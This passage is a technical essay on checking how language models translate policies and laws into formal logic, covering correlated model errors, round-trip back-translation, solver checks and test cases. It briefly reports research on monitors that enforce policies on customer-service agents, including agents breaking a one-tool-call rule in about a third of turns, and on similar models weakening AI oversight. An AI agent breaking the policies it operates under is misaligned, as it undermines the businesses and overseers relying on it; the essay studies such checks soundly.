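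The same argument applies to translation, with rules in place of inputs and models in place of programmers. Suppose 90% of a policy's rules are easy, and each model mistranslates them 1% of the time. The other 10% are hard, and each model mistranslates them half the time. The average error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. If their errors were independent, two models would both fail on 5.9% × 5.9%, or 0.35%, of the rules. In fact they both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, about seven times as many, and nearly all of these are hard rules.

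Voting helps little in this example. On a hard rule, the chance that at least two of three translators are wrong is still one half. Over the whole policy, a vote of three would lower the error rate from 5.9% to 5.0%, compared with 1.0% if the errors were independent. Where more than half of the translators get a rule wrong, extra votes raise the error rate. If 60% misread a rule, a single translator is wrong 60% of the time and a majority of three about 65%.

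In theory, two models can fail together even less often than if their errors were independent. Popov and Littlewood describe a later extension of the model, by Littlewood and Miller, in which the teams must use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Suppose two translators each find a tenth of the rules hard, as before, but a different tenth. Each still fails on 5.9% of the rules, but both fail on only 0.11%. The benefit of a second model therefore depends on whether it finds different rules hard, which can only be established by testing.

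### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI agents. They used 23 models, running in five agent systems such as Claude Code and Codex, and three programming languages, for a total of 69 runs. Twelve runs produced no program, five programs crashed, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. They ran the other 48 programs on a million random inputs.

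Of these programs, 27 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the overlap, because most of the 115 expected coincidences involve the worst program. The other programs failed about 8,100 times in all, and the worst program would fail alongside them by chance on roughly 85 inputs. The Rust programs alone had 419 coincident failures, compared with five expected if failures were independent. The Pascal programs and the Python programs also had 419 each.

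Changing the programming language did little to make programs fail on different inputs. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs from different agent systems also had identical failures.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle can be far too large, and the program can report that the points don't fit when they do. For example, if the outer two points are 2 units apart and the third lies 0.1 units off the midpoint between them, a circle of radius 1 contains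 all three, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5.

Another group of failures came from an ambiguous clause about angles. The specification allows a program to measure an angle either as a value from 0 to 180 degrees or through its complement in a full circle. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but programs must compare numbers with a supplied function that ignores very small relative differences, so the methods can disagree when an angle is extremely close to the threshold. The programs in this group, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed only because they used one method and the reference program used the other.

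Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the failures involving angles, but the circle mistake looks more like an ordinary error on a hard problem, since the specification does require checking whether the points fit inside the circle.

The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 programs and counted a trio as failing on an input if at least two members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419.

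These averages combine 11,844 trios that never failed with 5,452 that failed an average of about 416 times each. Voting therefore usually either removed every failure or left the circle mistake almost untouched. Two sound programs always outvoted the single worst program, which accounts for more than half of the average of 387, but voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

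Choosing a good agent would have worked better than voting. All 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests handled the million inputs without a failure.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

A result from one specification with one notorious trap might not generalize. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and recorded which of the other tests each remaining program failed. If two programs fail independently, and one fails 6 of 30 tests and the other fails 5, they should share 6 × 5 / 30 = 1 failure on average. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum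 size, about 72% did.

Majority voting raised average reliability only from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. That is 43 to 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, voting achieved only 24 to 27% of that gain. Varying the prompt had almost no effect, so rewording a prompt three ways for one model is a poor substitute for using three models. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The best pair scored 0.97.

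The chance baseline treats all tests within a group as equally hard, so part of the excess reflects hard tests. Eckhardt and Lee described this mechanism, and the excess makes a vote less reliable whatever its cause. A more serious limitation is that the twelve models do not include the strongest of 2026. However, the contest problems are precise and have one correct behaviour, so they lack the ambiguity that would give models another reason to fail together.

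The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the programs made the same mistake of using only totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values in it were arranged. Programs that fail on different inputs can therefore still contain the same underlying mistake.

### Wrong in the same way

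Comparing two models' formal rules can reveal a problem even when both rules are wrong, if their errors differ. Suppose one model drops the hospital exception from the refund policy and another widens it to all businesses. A solver that compares the two rules will find a case where they differ, such as an unapproved $800 refund to a hospital, which the first rule blocks and the second allows. If both models widen the exception to all businesses, their rules are equivalent and the solver finds no difference.

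Eckhardt and Lee deliberately counted both identical errors and different errors as failures. They had flight control in mind, where nobody can take over while the programs disagree. A company can respond to a disagreement by holding a refund until a manager has looked at it, so two different errors are far less dangerous there than two identical ones.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used two public collections of results, one with 71 models and one with 349. In the first, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time. In the second, most questions had ten options, and the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

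Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but models from different companies could still make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and size.

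Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, take two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 1.3%, for an expected agreement of about 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28. An older measure would have rated two models that are always wrong as perfectly similar, even if they never gave the same answer. Across 130 models, κ between models of similar accuracy from different developers rose with accuracy.

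Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of their stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, which seems to contradict this result. But they counted shared failures whatever the wrong output was, whereas the multiple-choice studies measured whether the answers matched.

Some agreement among models also comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. But such questions are rare and cannot account for most of the overlap.

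The closest evidence from law is about how well models know the law, not how well they translate it into formal rules. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions to answer from memory. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may overstate the risk for models translating law, because they have the text in front of them. The figure would also be too high if it includes questions that only one model got wrong, since those would count as full agreement.

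A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse mainly because the models' errors were correlated, rather than because some models were weak. The models averaged about 75%, and if their errors had been independent, a majority of 15 would have been right about 98% of the time.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provides no way to tell which model to trust. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that no method that picks one of the models' answers can exceed this figure, because any pick is wrong when all the models are wrong.

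### Choosing models that differ

Choosing models from different families, such as a Claude and a Gemini, seems the natural way to reduce the overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested this with 15 open models and true-or-false claims, where two wrong verdicts are always the same verdict. The researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The rate at which both accept a false claim is

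p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The formula shows why the family matters so little: a second model that makes fewer errors can be worth more than one whose errors are merely less similar.

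Choosing models by their measured behavior works better than choosing them by name. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest drop was 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. But they also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers there and left 5.5 more questions unanswered, so their advantage on that benchmark came from giving no answer where the other groups gave a wrong one.

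### What disagreement is good for

A policy translator can likewise send a rule to a person when the models disagree. The table continues the example in which 10% of the rules are hard. It assumes that when both translations in a pair are wrong, they have the same wrong meaning a quarter of the time, which was the higher of the two rates in the study of specifications written by way of two languages.

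| Per 1,000 rules | If errors were independent | With 10% hard rules |
|---|---|---|
| Both translations right | 885 | 907 |
| Exactly one wrong | 111 | 68 |
| Both wrong, in different ways | 3 | 19 |
| Both wrong, in the same way | 1 | 6 |

With hard rules, the comparison flags 87 of the 1,000. If the reviewers correct all of these, six faults remain, compared with 59 with a single translator. If identical errors were as common as in the first collection of Kim, Garg and colleagues, 15 faults would remain. The comparison is useful even though the errors are far from independent. Amazon's checker uses agreement in a similar way, by having three models translate the same text.

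The flagged rules are also the ones that most need attention. In the example, hard rules make up a tenth of the policy but more than three quarters of the flagged rules. Some flagged rules will be ambiguous rather than hard, in which case neither translation is necessarily wrong. When nine models formalized EU law, their disagreement over police use of biometric systems matched a real dispute about what the AI Act says. A majority vote would have picked one reading without revealing the dispute.

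For this to work, the translations must use the same vocabulary, and the models must work separately so that none copies another's mistakes.

Agreement between two translations is weaker evidence that they are correct after a company's reviewers have resolved the differences between them. Popov and Littlewood point out that testing two programs against each other makes each more reliable but also makes them more alike. Once every disagreement is resolved, any remaining faults are in both translations, so comparing them again cannot find those faults.

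### How to run the experiment on regulations

These studies tested programs, exam questions and true-or-false claims. None measured how often different models mistranslate the same rule of a regulation, or how often they do so in the same way. Vernie and Grabmair's comparison of EU provisions shows how often models agree, but without an accepted correct version, we can't tell whether models that agree are right or have made the same error.

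Adapting the 1986 design could fill this gap. Lawyers would choose several hundred provisions and write a formal version of each in a fixed vocabulary. They would set aside provisions with more than one defensible reading. Several models from different companies would then translate every provision without seeing the lawyers' versions or one another's work.

A solver would compare each translation with the lawyers' version, then group the wrong translations that are equivalent to one another. For every pair of models, the researchers could report how often each is wrong, how often both are wrong, and how often both are wrong in the same way. Following Nogueira and colleagues, they should report results for simple provisions separately from results for those with nested exceptions or unusual time limits, to see how much of the overlap comes from the difficulty of the provisions.

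If nearly all the models agree on a version that differs from the lawyers', someone should check the lawyers' version before counting an error.

The number of rules matters because accurate models rarely mistranslate the same rule by chance. If two models each mistranslate 5.9% of rules, 1,000 rules are enough to distinguish the 25 shared failures in the example from the three or four expected if their errors were independent. If each mistranslates only 1%, independent errors would be expected to coincide once in 10,000 rules, so the researchers would need a very large collection or a deliberately hard one. Tax forms would be a good place to start because several models have already translated the same forms line by line, and a reference version exists.

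## Does translating the logic back into plain language expose faults?

When two models misread a rule the same way, their formulas match, and only a comparison with the source text can reveal the fault. Many people who know a policy can't read formulas, so a model could translate the formula back into English for them. The *round-trip check* replaces the human reader with a solver. A model turns the back-translation into a second formula, and the solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. Nobody has to write a correct version first, which makes the check attractive for long statutes.

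### How the check works

Amrollahi and colleagues tested a round-trip check on Texas traffic and wildlife law. On the refund policy, their procedure would run as follows:

1. The model formalizes the policy as (amount > 500 and not hospital) implies approved.
2. A separate call gives the model this formula without the policy. The model describes it in English, perhaps as "If a refund exceeds $500 and the customer is not a hospital, a manager must have approved it."
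3. Another call gives the model only this description, and it writes a second formula.
4. The solver searches for a case in which one formula is true and the other false.

UNSAT is the good result here because it means the two formulas are equivalent. But when a solver checks a single refund, UNSAT means the refund breaks the rule.

If the formulas differ, a model acting as judge looks for the translation that first changed the meaning. It compares the source text with the first formula, then that formula with the back-translation, then the back-translation with the second formula, and stops at the first mismatch. The system rewrites the faulty translation using the judge's explanation, redoes any later translations, and runs the solver again. It does this up to three times.

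In principle, the check works with any formal language that has a test of equivalence, but in a proof assistant such as Lean that test can be too easy to pass. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that any two provable theorems are logically equivalent because both are true, so a theorem about triangles is equivalent to one about prime numbers. The refund rule avoids this problem because some refunds satisfy it and others don't. But a faulty rule that is true whatever happens is equivalent to every other rule that is always true.

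### Results on Texas law

The study used 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code, on matters such as passing, signalling and speed limits, and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code, on licences, hunting seasons and protected species. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each translated both sets, but one wildlife rule was excluded from GPT-5.2's results because the model never produced a usable formula for it. The researchers compared repairing the diagnosed translation with two simpler methods: rewriting a randomly chosen translation and starting again from the source text. The table gives the share of rules whose two formulas were equivalent.

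| Rules | Model | No repair | Random translation rewritten | Everything redone | Diagnosed translation rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

Much of the improvement comes from more attempts. The system stops as soon as the formulas match, so agreement rises even when it chooses at random which translation to rewrite. Diagnosis helped Claude most on the traffic rules, where it also took fewer model calls, about 7 per repaired rule compared with 20 for starting again. On the wildlife rules, diagnosis had a small lead over starting again, but the lead disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment twice.

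GPT-5.2's own diagnoses did not improve its results. They traced the fault to the first formula in 83% of rounds for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules, so the system redid almost everything each time. When Claude diagnosed the faults and GPT-5.2 still did all the translating and rewriting, agreement reached 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

The wording of the prompt caused most of GPT-5.2's trouble. When told to check the translations in order, it identified the first formula as faulty in 84% of traffic cases and 96% of wildlife cases among the rules that had failed the first check. When it was told to consider all three together, those figures fell to 9% and 16%. Claude's diagnoses were not fully reliable either. One of the researchers examined 11 rules that had failed under Claude and agreed with its diagnosis on seven.

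### Rules that resisted repair

For 26 rules, none of the three repair methods produced agreement. Amrollahi and colleagues found four recurring patterns among these rules. The examples in the table are invented additions to the refund policy.

| Pattern | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing vocabulary | The two formulas replace a missing concept with different substitutes | The policy mentions store credit, but the vocabulary has only "refund" and "discount" |
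| Compound conditions | The two formulas group "and" and "or" differently | "Goods that are damaged or late and unopened qualify" |
| Exceptions | The back-translation restates an exception as a rule, and the second formula inverts its meaning | "Hospitals need no approval" becomes "refunds to hospitals go out without approval", and then a ban on approving them |
| Conditional thresholds | A translation drops the link between a limit and the fact it depends on | "The limit is $500, or $1,000 in December" becomes a limit of $500 |

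Policies and regulations are full of such rules, and a disagreement that remains after several rounds of repair is a good reason to show the rule to a person. If the vocabulary lacks a concept, that person can add it, which retranslation cannot do. However, the study formalized each rule separately, so it could not reveal faults in how rules refer to one another.

### Does agreement mean that the rule is right?

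The researchers compared each source text with its back-translation to check whether rules that passed had kept their meaning. They used a small language model trained for natural language inference (NLI) to estimate whether each text followed from the other, then sorted the results into six categories, such as equivalent, stricter than the original, looser than the original, and contradictory. They counted a rule as having drifted if the two texts contradicted each other or seemed unrelated. Across all the repair methods, 16% of the rules that passed had drifted, compared with 29% of those that failed.

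The measure exaggerates this gap because the researchers defined drift by the two categories that best separated passing rules from failing ones. Back-translations that seemed stricter than the original were more common among rules that passed (22%) than among rules that failed (16%). The researchers attribute this to wordy back-translations, which the NLI model misclassifies as stricter. But a back-translation that omits the hospital exception really is stricter than the policy, and one that exempts all businesses is looser. The measure counts neither as drift, so it leaves out two of the most important kinds of fault.

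The measure also raises many false alarms. *FOL-Proof* tested two-way NLI on three sets of formulas, some correct and some with one planted fault. Depending on the set, two-way NLI rejected 77 to 83% of the faulty formulas, but also 30 to 69% of the correct ones.

There is little human evidence. One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules without knowing the solver's verdicts. The researcher judged 1 of the 14 that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed to be not quite faithful. If the verdict were unrelated to faithfulness, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. All four formulas had a single detail wrong, such as a bound or a qualifier. One wrong detail can matter a lot, for example if it sets a limit at $5,000 instead of $500.

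Even if the rates in the sample are right, most unfaithful formulas would pass. After repair, 194 of Claude's 227 rules passed and 33 failed. At those rates, about 14 of the 194 and 9 of the 33 would be unfaithful.

### Does repair improve the rule or only the agreement?

The published counts let readers compare drift before and after the diagnosed translation was repaired. The table combines both models and both sets of rules, so most rules appear twice.

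| | Rules that passed | Of these, drifted | Rules that failed | Of these, drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 258 | 39 (15%) | 195 | 47 (24%) |
| After repair | 378 | 57 (15%) | 75 | 23 (31%) |

Repair brought 120 more rules into agreement, and 18 of these, again 15%, had drifted, so the newly passing rules look no worse than those that passed at once. But while the share of all rules that passed rose from 57% to 83%, the number that had drifted fell only from 86 to 80 of 453. When Claude diagnosed the faults in GPT-5.2's 226 rules, the number that passed rose from 143 to 208, while the number that had drifted fell only from 46 to 39.

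One explanation is that most repairs didn't change the formal rule. A company would use the first formula as its rule, but only 25% of Claude's diagnoses for traffic and 32% for wildlife placed the fault there. More than half placed it in the second formula, which exists only for the check. Rewriting the second formula cleared a false alarm if the diagnosis was right, but removed a genuine warning and left the fault in the rule if it was wrong. The judge also has access to both formulas, so its explanation may steer the rewrite towards the first formula.

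A high pass rate after repair is therefore weak evidence that the rules are faithful. A company that uses the check to choose rules for human review should also keep the verdicts from before the repair.

### How a dropped exception passes

Suppose that the first translation of the refund policy leaves out the hospital exception:

amount > 500 implies approved.

The model accurately describes this formula as "Every refund above $500 needs a manager's approval," then accurately translates that description back into the same formula. The solver returns UNSAT, and the rule passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and it applies to most of the faults that matter for rules. A limit of $5,000 or an exception for all businesses would also pass the check.

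Write x for the source text, F for formalizing and B for translating back. The check tests whether

F(B(F(x))) is equivalent to F(x).

The solver never compares anything with the source text, x. If the model describes every formula accurately and formalizes every description accurately, the rule passes the test even if F(x) is wrong. A disagreement arises only when a step after F(x) goes wrong, so with a better model, more faulty rules would pass as well as more correct ones. The judge reads the source text, but only for rules that have already failed.

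A fault in the first formula can still cause a disagreement if the English description of that formula is ambiguous. Suppose the policy says that a refund stops if any manager objects, but the formula stops it only if every manager objects. A model might describe the formula as "if the managers object, the refund stops", and then formalize this as a rule about any manager. The two formulas now differ, so the check exposes the fault by luck. The difficulty of a rule probably also matters, because a rule that confuses the model once is likely to confuse it again during the translation back. This could explain why rules that fail the check seem to be unfaithful somewhat more often.

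*FOL-Proof* used planted faults to test how much the round trip misses. The table compares the round trip with two checks that do use the source text. In one, a model reads the sentence and the formula and accepts or rejects the translation. In the other, the model compares the sentence with a back-translation, clause by clause. Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, did all the translating and judging for these checks. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA consist of simple sentences, and LongFaithCheck consists of long ones. Each cell gives the share of correct formulas the check accepted, then the share of faulty ones it rejected.

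| Check | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip with solver | 90% / 22% | 93% / 17% | 5% / 96% |
| Direct judgment | 80% / 98% | 95% / 98% | 99% / 50% |
| Clause-by-clause comparison | 53% / 86% | 98% / 98% | 59% / 68% |

On simple sentences, Qwen could usually translate a formula into English and back, so the round-trip check passed about four in five of the faulty formulas. On long sentences, Qwen usually failed to recover the same formula, so the check rejected nearly all formulas, whether correct or faulty. In both cases, the result depended mainly on how well Qwen translated and very little on whether the formula was faithful.

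The round trip did better on formulas that models had written than on formulas with planted faults. But many of the model-written formulas were malformed, and on three of four test sets, a check that rejected only malformed formulas told correct formulas from incorrect ones better than the round trip did.

### Comparing the source with the back-translation

The solver doesn't catch the dropped exception, but anyone who reads "Every refund above $500 needs a manager's approval" next to the policy can see that the exception for hospitals is missing. A back-translation is therefore useful even without a second formula, if a person or a model compares it with the source text.

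Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, had a model make this comparison for statements about Java programs. They first tried natural language inference (NLI) but found it too sensitive to phrasing. They replaced it with a check of whether each clause of the original appears in the back-translation and whether the back-translation adds anything.

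One example involves inserting an element into a list at a valid position, which may be just after the last element. A faulty formula required the position to be "less than the size" of the list, which excludes that case. The phrase appeared in the back-translation, and the judge lowered the score enough to reject the formula. Another faulty formula crashed when the inserted element was empty. In its back-translation, the element at that position simply "equals the inserted element", which would also describe a correct formula. The faulty formula got a perfect score, and only running the code exposed the fault.

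Liu and colleagues also measured how well each method ranks correct formulas above wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that judged the formula directly scored 0.62, and a simple comparison with the back-translation scored 0.61. The clause-by-clause method scored 0.62, or 0.66 when the judge could see the program's documentation. Translating back added little by itself. All the scores are closer to chance than to perfect.

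The two approaches can still complement each other, because they often flag different statements. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied both to mathematics textbooks that agents had translated into Lean. In one, a judge read the textbook statement and the Lean code. In the other, a model that saw only the code translated it back, and a model from a different family compared the result with the textbook. For a combinatorics textbook, each approach flagged just under a fifth of the statements as unfaithful. But their verdicts matched on only 78% of statements, so only about 8% can have been flagged by both.

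Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the direct judge's verdicts on another textbook and agreed with 18. In the other two, the judge had misinterpreted a convention of Lean's library and flagged a faithful statement. The researchers didn't regrade the verdicts based on back-translations, so it isn't clear which approach is usually right when they disagree.

According to the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), solvers give rigorous feedback on only part of the meaning, while a language model can assess all of it but offers no guarantee.

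### Back-translation with fixed templates

A model that translates a formula back may also inadvertently correct it. For example, the reversed refund rule is approved implies (amount > 500 and not hospital). A model might translate this as "Refunds above $500 need approval, except for hospitals," because that policy makes more sense. This is the original policy, so someone who compares the two texts finds nothing wrong.

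A program with fixed templates can't hide a fault this way, because it always replaces each symbol with the same phrase. It would print "If a manager has approved the refund, then the amount is above $500 and the customer is not a hospital," which is clumsy but makes the mistake visible. Templates can still miss errors in how the variables are set, because the phrases for the variables usually come from the model that wrote the formula. For example, the template prints "hospital" even if the system sets that variable to true for every business.

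None of the studies described here measured how many faults readers find when templates translate the logic back into plain language. The main system in *FOL-Proof* uses fixed rules in the opposite direction, from English to logic. A hand-written grammar of English lists the possible readings of a sentence, a program converts each reading into a formula, and Z3 compares each formula with the model's. The system accepts the model's formula if it matches any reading and rejects it only after trying every reading that it can convert. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

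This system judged all 2,000 planted-fault cases in LongFaithCheck correctly. On ProofWriter's correct formulas, it accepted 78% and gave no verdict on the rest. Its few wrong acceptances came from readings that the grammar allows but people rarely intend. For instance, it would accept "no refund is approved" as a reading of "some refunds are not approved".

The system achieves this accuracy by covering only a very limited range of English. It does not handle words such as "must" and "may", most expressions of time, or arithmetic, and long sentences can have thousands of possible readings. It could not check even the one-sentence refund policy, which depends on whether an amount is above $500.

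## Which faults do solvers and test cases catch?

Solvers easily handle arithmetic that a grammar of English cannot. But the faults that a solver or test can find depend on what it compares the formal rules with. Some checks examine only the rules, others compare them with the source text, and others compare the rules' results on individual cases with the correct answers.

### Checking the rules by themselves

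A solver can find some faults in the rules without reference to the policy. In the table, R stands for all the rules joined by "and", and "P implies Q" is one of those rules. In each check, a result of UNSAT is the warning sign.

| Check | Formula for the solver | What UNSAT means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | R | No case satisfies all the rules |
| Triviality | not (P implies Q) | No case can break the rule |
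| Vacuity | R and P | No permitted case ever triggers the rule |
| Redundancy | all the other rules and not (P implies Q) | The other rules already imply this one |

The consistency check misses many contradictions. Suppose one rule requires approval for every refund above $500 and another forbids it. A $200 refund satisfies both, so the solver returns SAT. The vacuity check adds the condition `amount > 500`, and the solver then returns UNSAT, because no refund above $500 can satisfy both rules.

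A vacuity check can also expose a wrong number. Suppose a policy caps refunds at $3,000 and requires approval for those above $500. If the model writes the cap as $300, no permitted refund is above $500, so the approval rule never applies. The check doesn't show which rule is wrong, but a person who looks at both will probably notice the missing zero.

A program can find some faults by checking only the names in the rules. For each set of rules, the policy checker from Amazon Web Services (AWS) lists conflicting rules, variables that no rule uses, and groups of rules that have no variables in common, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinitionQualityReport*. A similar list would have helped with the Australian telephone code, where models gave a condition a name that appeared nowhere else. In Datalog, such a condition is always false, and a program can find it by listing every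 condition that no rule or input can supply. An SMT solver's vacuity check misses it because the solver can set the variable to true.

AWS warns that conflicting rules make its checker return "impossible" for every request, so they tend to be noticed quickly. A rule with no "if" part can be harder to notice. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that consists only of the variable `eligibleForParentalLeave`, which makes everyone eligible. The rules remain consistent, and the problem appears only when someone mentions an employee who is not eligible. A program can list rules of this form, but a person has to judge them, because some, such as `accountBalance >= 0`, are useful.

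All three faulty refund rules pass the solver's checks. One drops the hospital exception, one widens it to all businesses, and one reverses the implication. An approved $800 refund to a private customer satisfies each rule and makes its left side true, so none is inconsistent or vacuous. Each rule can also be broken. An unapproved $800 refund to a private customer breaks the first two, and an approved $200 refund breaks the third. None is redundant, because there are no other rules to imply it.

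The list of unused variables might reveal a dropped or widened exception. If someone fixed the vocabulary in advance and included `hospital`, the rules with those faults would leave that variable unused, and it would appear in the list. But if the model chose the vocabulary itself and overlooked the exception, it would never have declared the variable, so the list would not include it.

### Comparing the rules with the text

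Palumbo and colleagues check translated policies in two directions before their monitor enforces them. The *coverage* check tests whether at least one formal rule represents each requirement in the text. The *faithfulness* check tests whether the text justifies each formal rule. If either check fails, the cause may be a mistranslation or an ambiguous policy, and either way someone has to revise the formal rules.

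For the refund policy, the coverage check can find the dropped exception only if it treats "hospitals are exempt" as a separate requirement. If it treats the whole sentence as one requirement, the rule about refunds above $500 seems to cover it. The widened exception passes the coverage check because a rule about exemptions exists, but the faithfulness check should reject it because nothing in the policy exempts bookshops.

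Palumbo and colleagues measured how well their monitor enforces policies, how many tasks agents complete and how much time and money the monitor takes, but not how many translation faults the two checks find. One of their experiments shows a gap in coverage. They translated the airline and retail policies of τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, into Datalog. Both policies allow only one tool call at a time, but the Datalog rules don't enforce this. Under the airline policy, agents broke this requirement in 34.5% of tool-using turns without the monitor and 34.0% with it.

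A requirement can also have a rule that is too loose, which a coverage check would not catch. The Datalog version of the airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking, but accepts a "yes" from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even one about a different booking.

AWS's checker automates both comparisons. It splits the source document into single statements, links each rule to the statements that support it, and scores the policy separately for coverage and accuracy. AWS intends the resulting report for people who know the policy but can't read logic. They can look for statements with no rule attached, which is easier than spotting a missing rule in a list of formulas.

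Both kinds of comparison depend on whoever judges the match, and Amster and colleagues measured how well models judge it. Their benchmark has 3,234 pairs, each with an English requirement and a formal version that may or may not be faithful to it. The formal versions are contracts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, or theorems in Lean and two other proof assistants. In nearly a third of the pairs, the researchers rewrote the formal version without changing its meaning, so a judge can't do well just by spotting edits.

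In 182 of the Dafny pairs, the contract and the requirement disagree, yet the verifier accepts every program. The benchmark's design required this, so the figure doesn't show how common such faults are. In one example, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list, but the contract describes removing the last.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each requirement directly with its formal version, its success rates on faithful and unfaithful pairs averaged between 80 and 84%, depending on the language. The researchers' tool, claimcheck, has Sonnet compare the requirement with a back-translation of the formal version instead, which raised the average to between 88 and 93%. For Dafny, the tool accepted 91.7% of the faithful contracts and rejected 94.5% of the unfaithful ones.

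The proof-assistant results are less informative about rules, because in two of the three languages more than 80% of the planted faults turned the statement into its opposite, which is probably easier to notice than a wrong limit. In Lean, where many of the faults were changed numbers or inequalities, claimcheck rejected 88.4% of the unfaithful statements. Sonnet rejected 95.9% when it compared the two versions directly, using a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches, but it also rejected many more faithful statements than claimcheck did. The overall advantage of back-translation also disappeared with the strongest judge the researchers tried.

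### Testing the rules on cases

Test cases can catch faults without anyone reading a formula. Each one pairs a situation with the correct verdict and fails if the formal rule gives a different verdict. Three test refunds are enough to expose all three faulty rules and any wrong limit in whole dollars.

| Refund without approval | Correct verdict | Faults it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| $800, hospital | allow | Exception dropped |
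| $500, bookshop | allow | Limit too low, or "at least $500" instead of "above $500" |
| $501, bookshop | forbid | Exception widened, implication reversed, limit too high |

An unapproved $200 refund to a bookshop exposes only one of these faults, a limit below $200. A company would learn almost nothing from running thousands of such refunds through the rule.

A solver can find the informative cases. A program makes a small change to the rule, such as replacing `amount > 500` with `amount >= 500`, and the solver searches for a case on which the two versions differ. Here they differ only on an unapproved refund of exactly $500 to a customer that is not a hospital. A manager then decides whether the policy allows that refund.

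AWS's documentation contains a parental-leave policy and a formal rule that differ only for an employee with exactly 12 months of service. The policy, in *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, requires at least 12 months, while the rule, in the guide to concepts, has `tenureMonths > 12`.

AWS's checker also generates scenarios that the rules allow and asks a person to accept or reject each one, starting with those most likely to be wrong. In one scenario, a full-time employee with three months of service is eligible for parental leave. The formal rule just mentioned would allow this because it makes full-time employees with more than 12 months of service eligible but doesn't exclude anyone else. A reviewer who rejects the scenario has found a missing rule without having to read formal logic.

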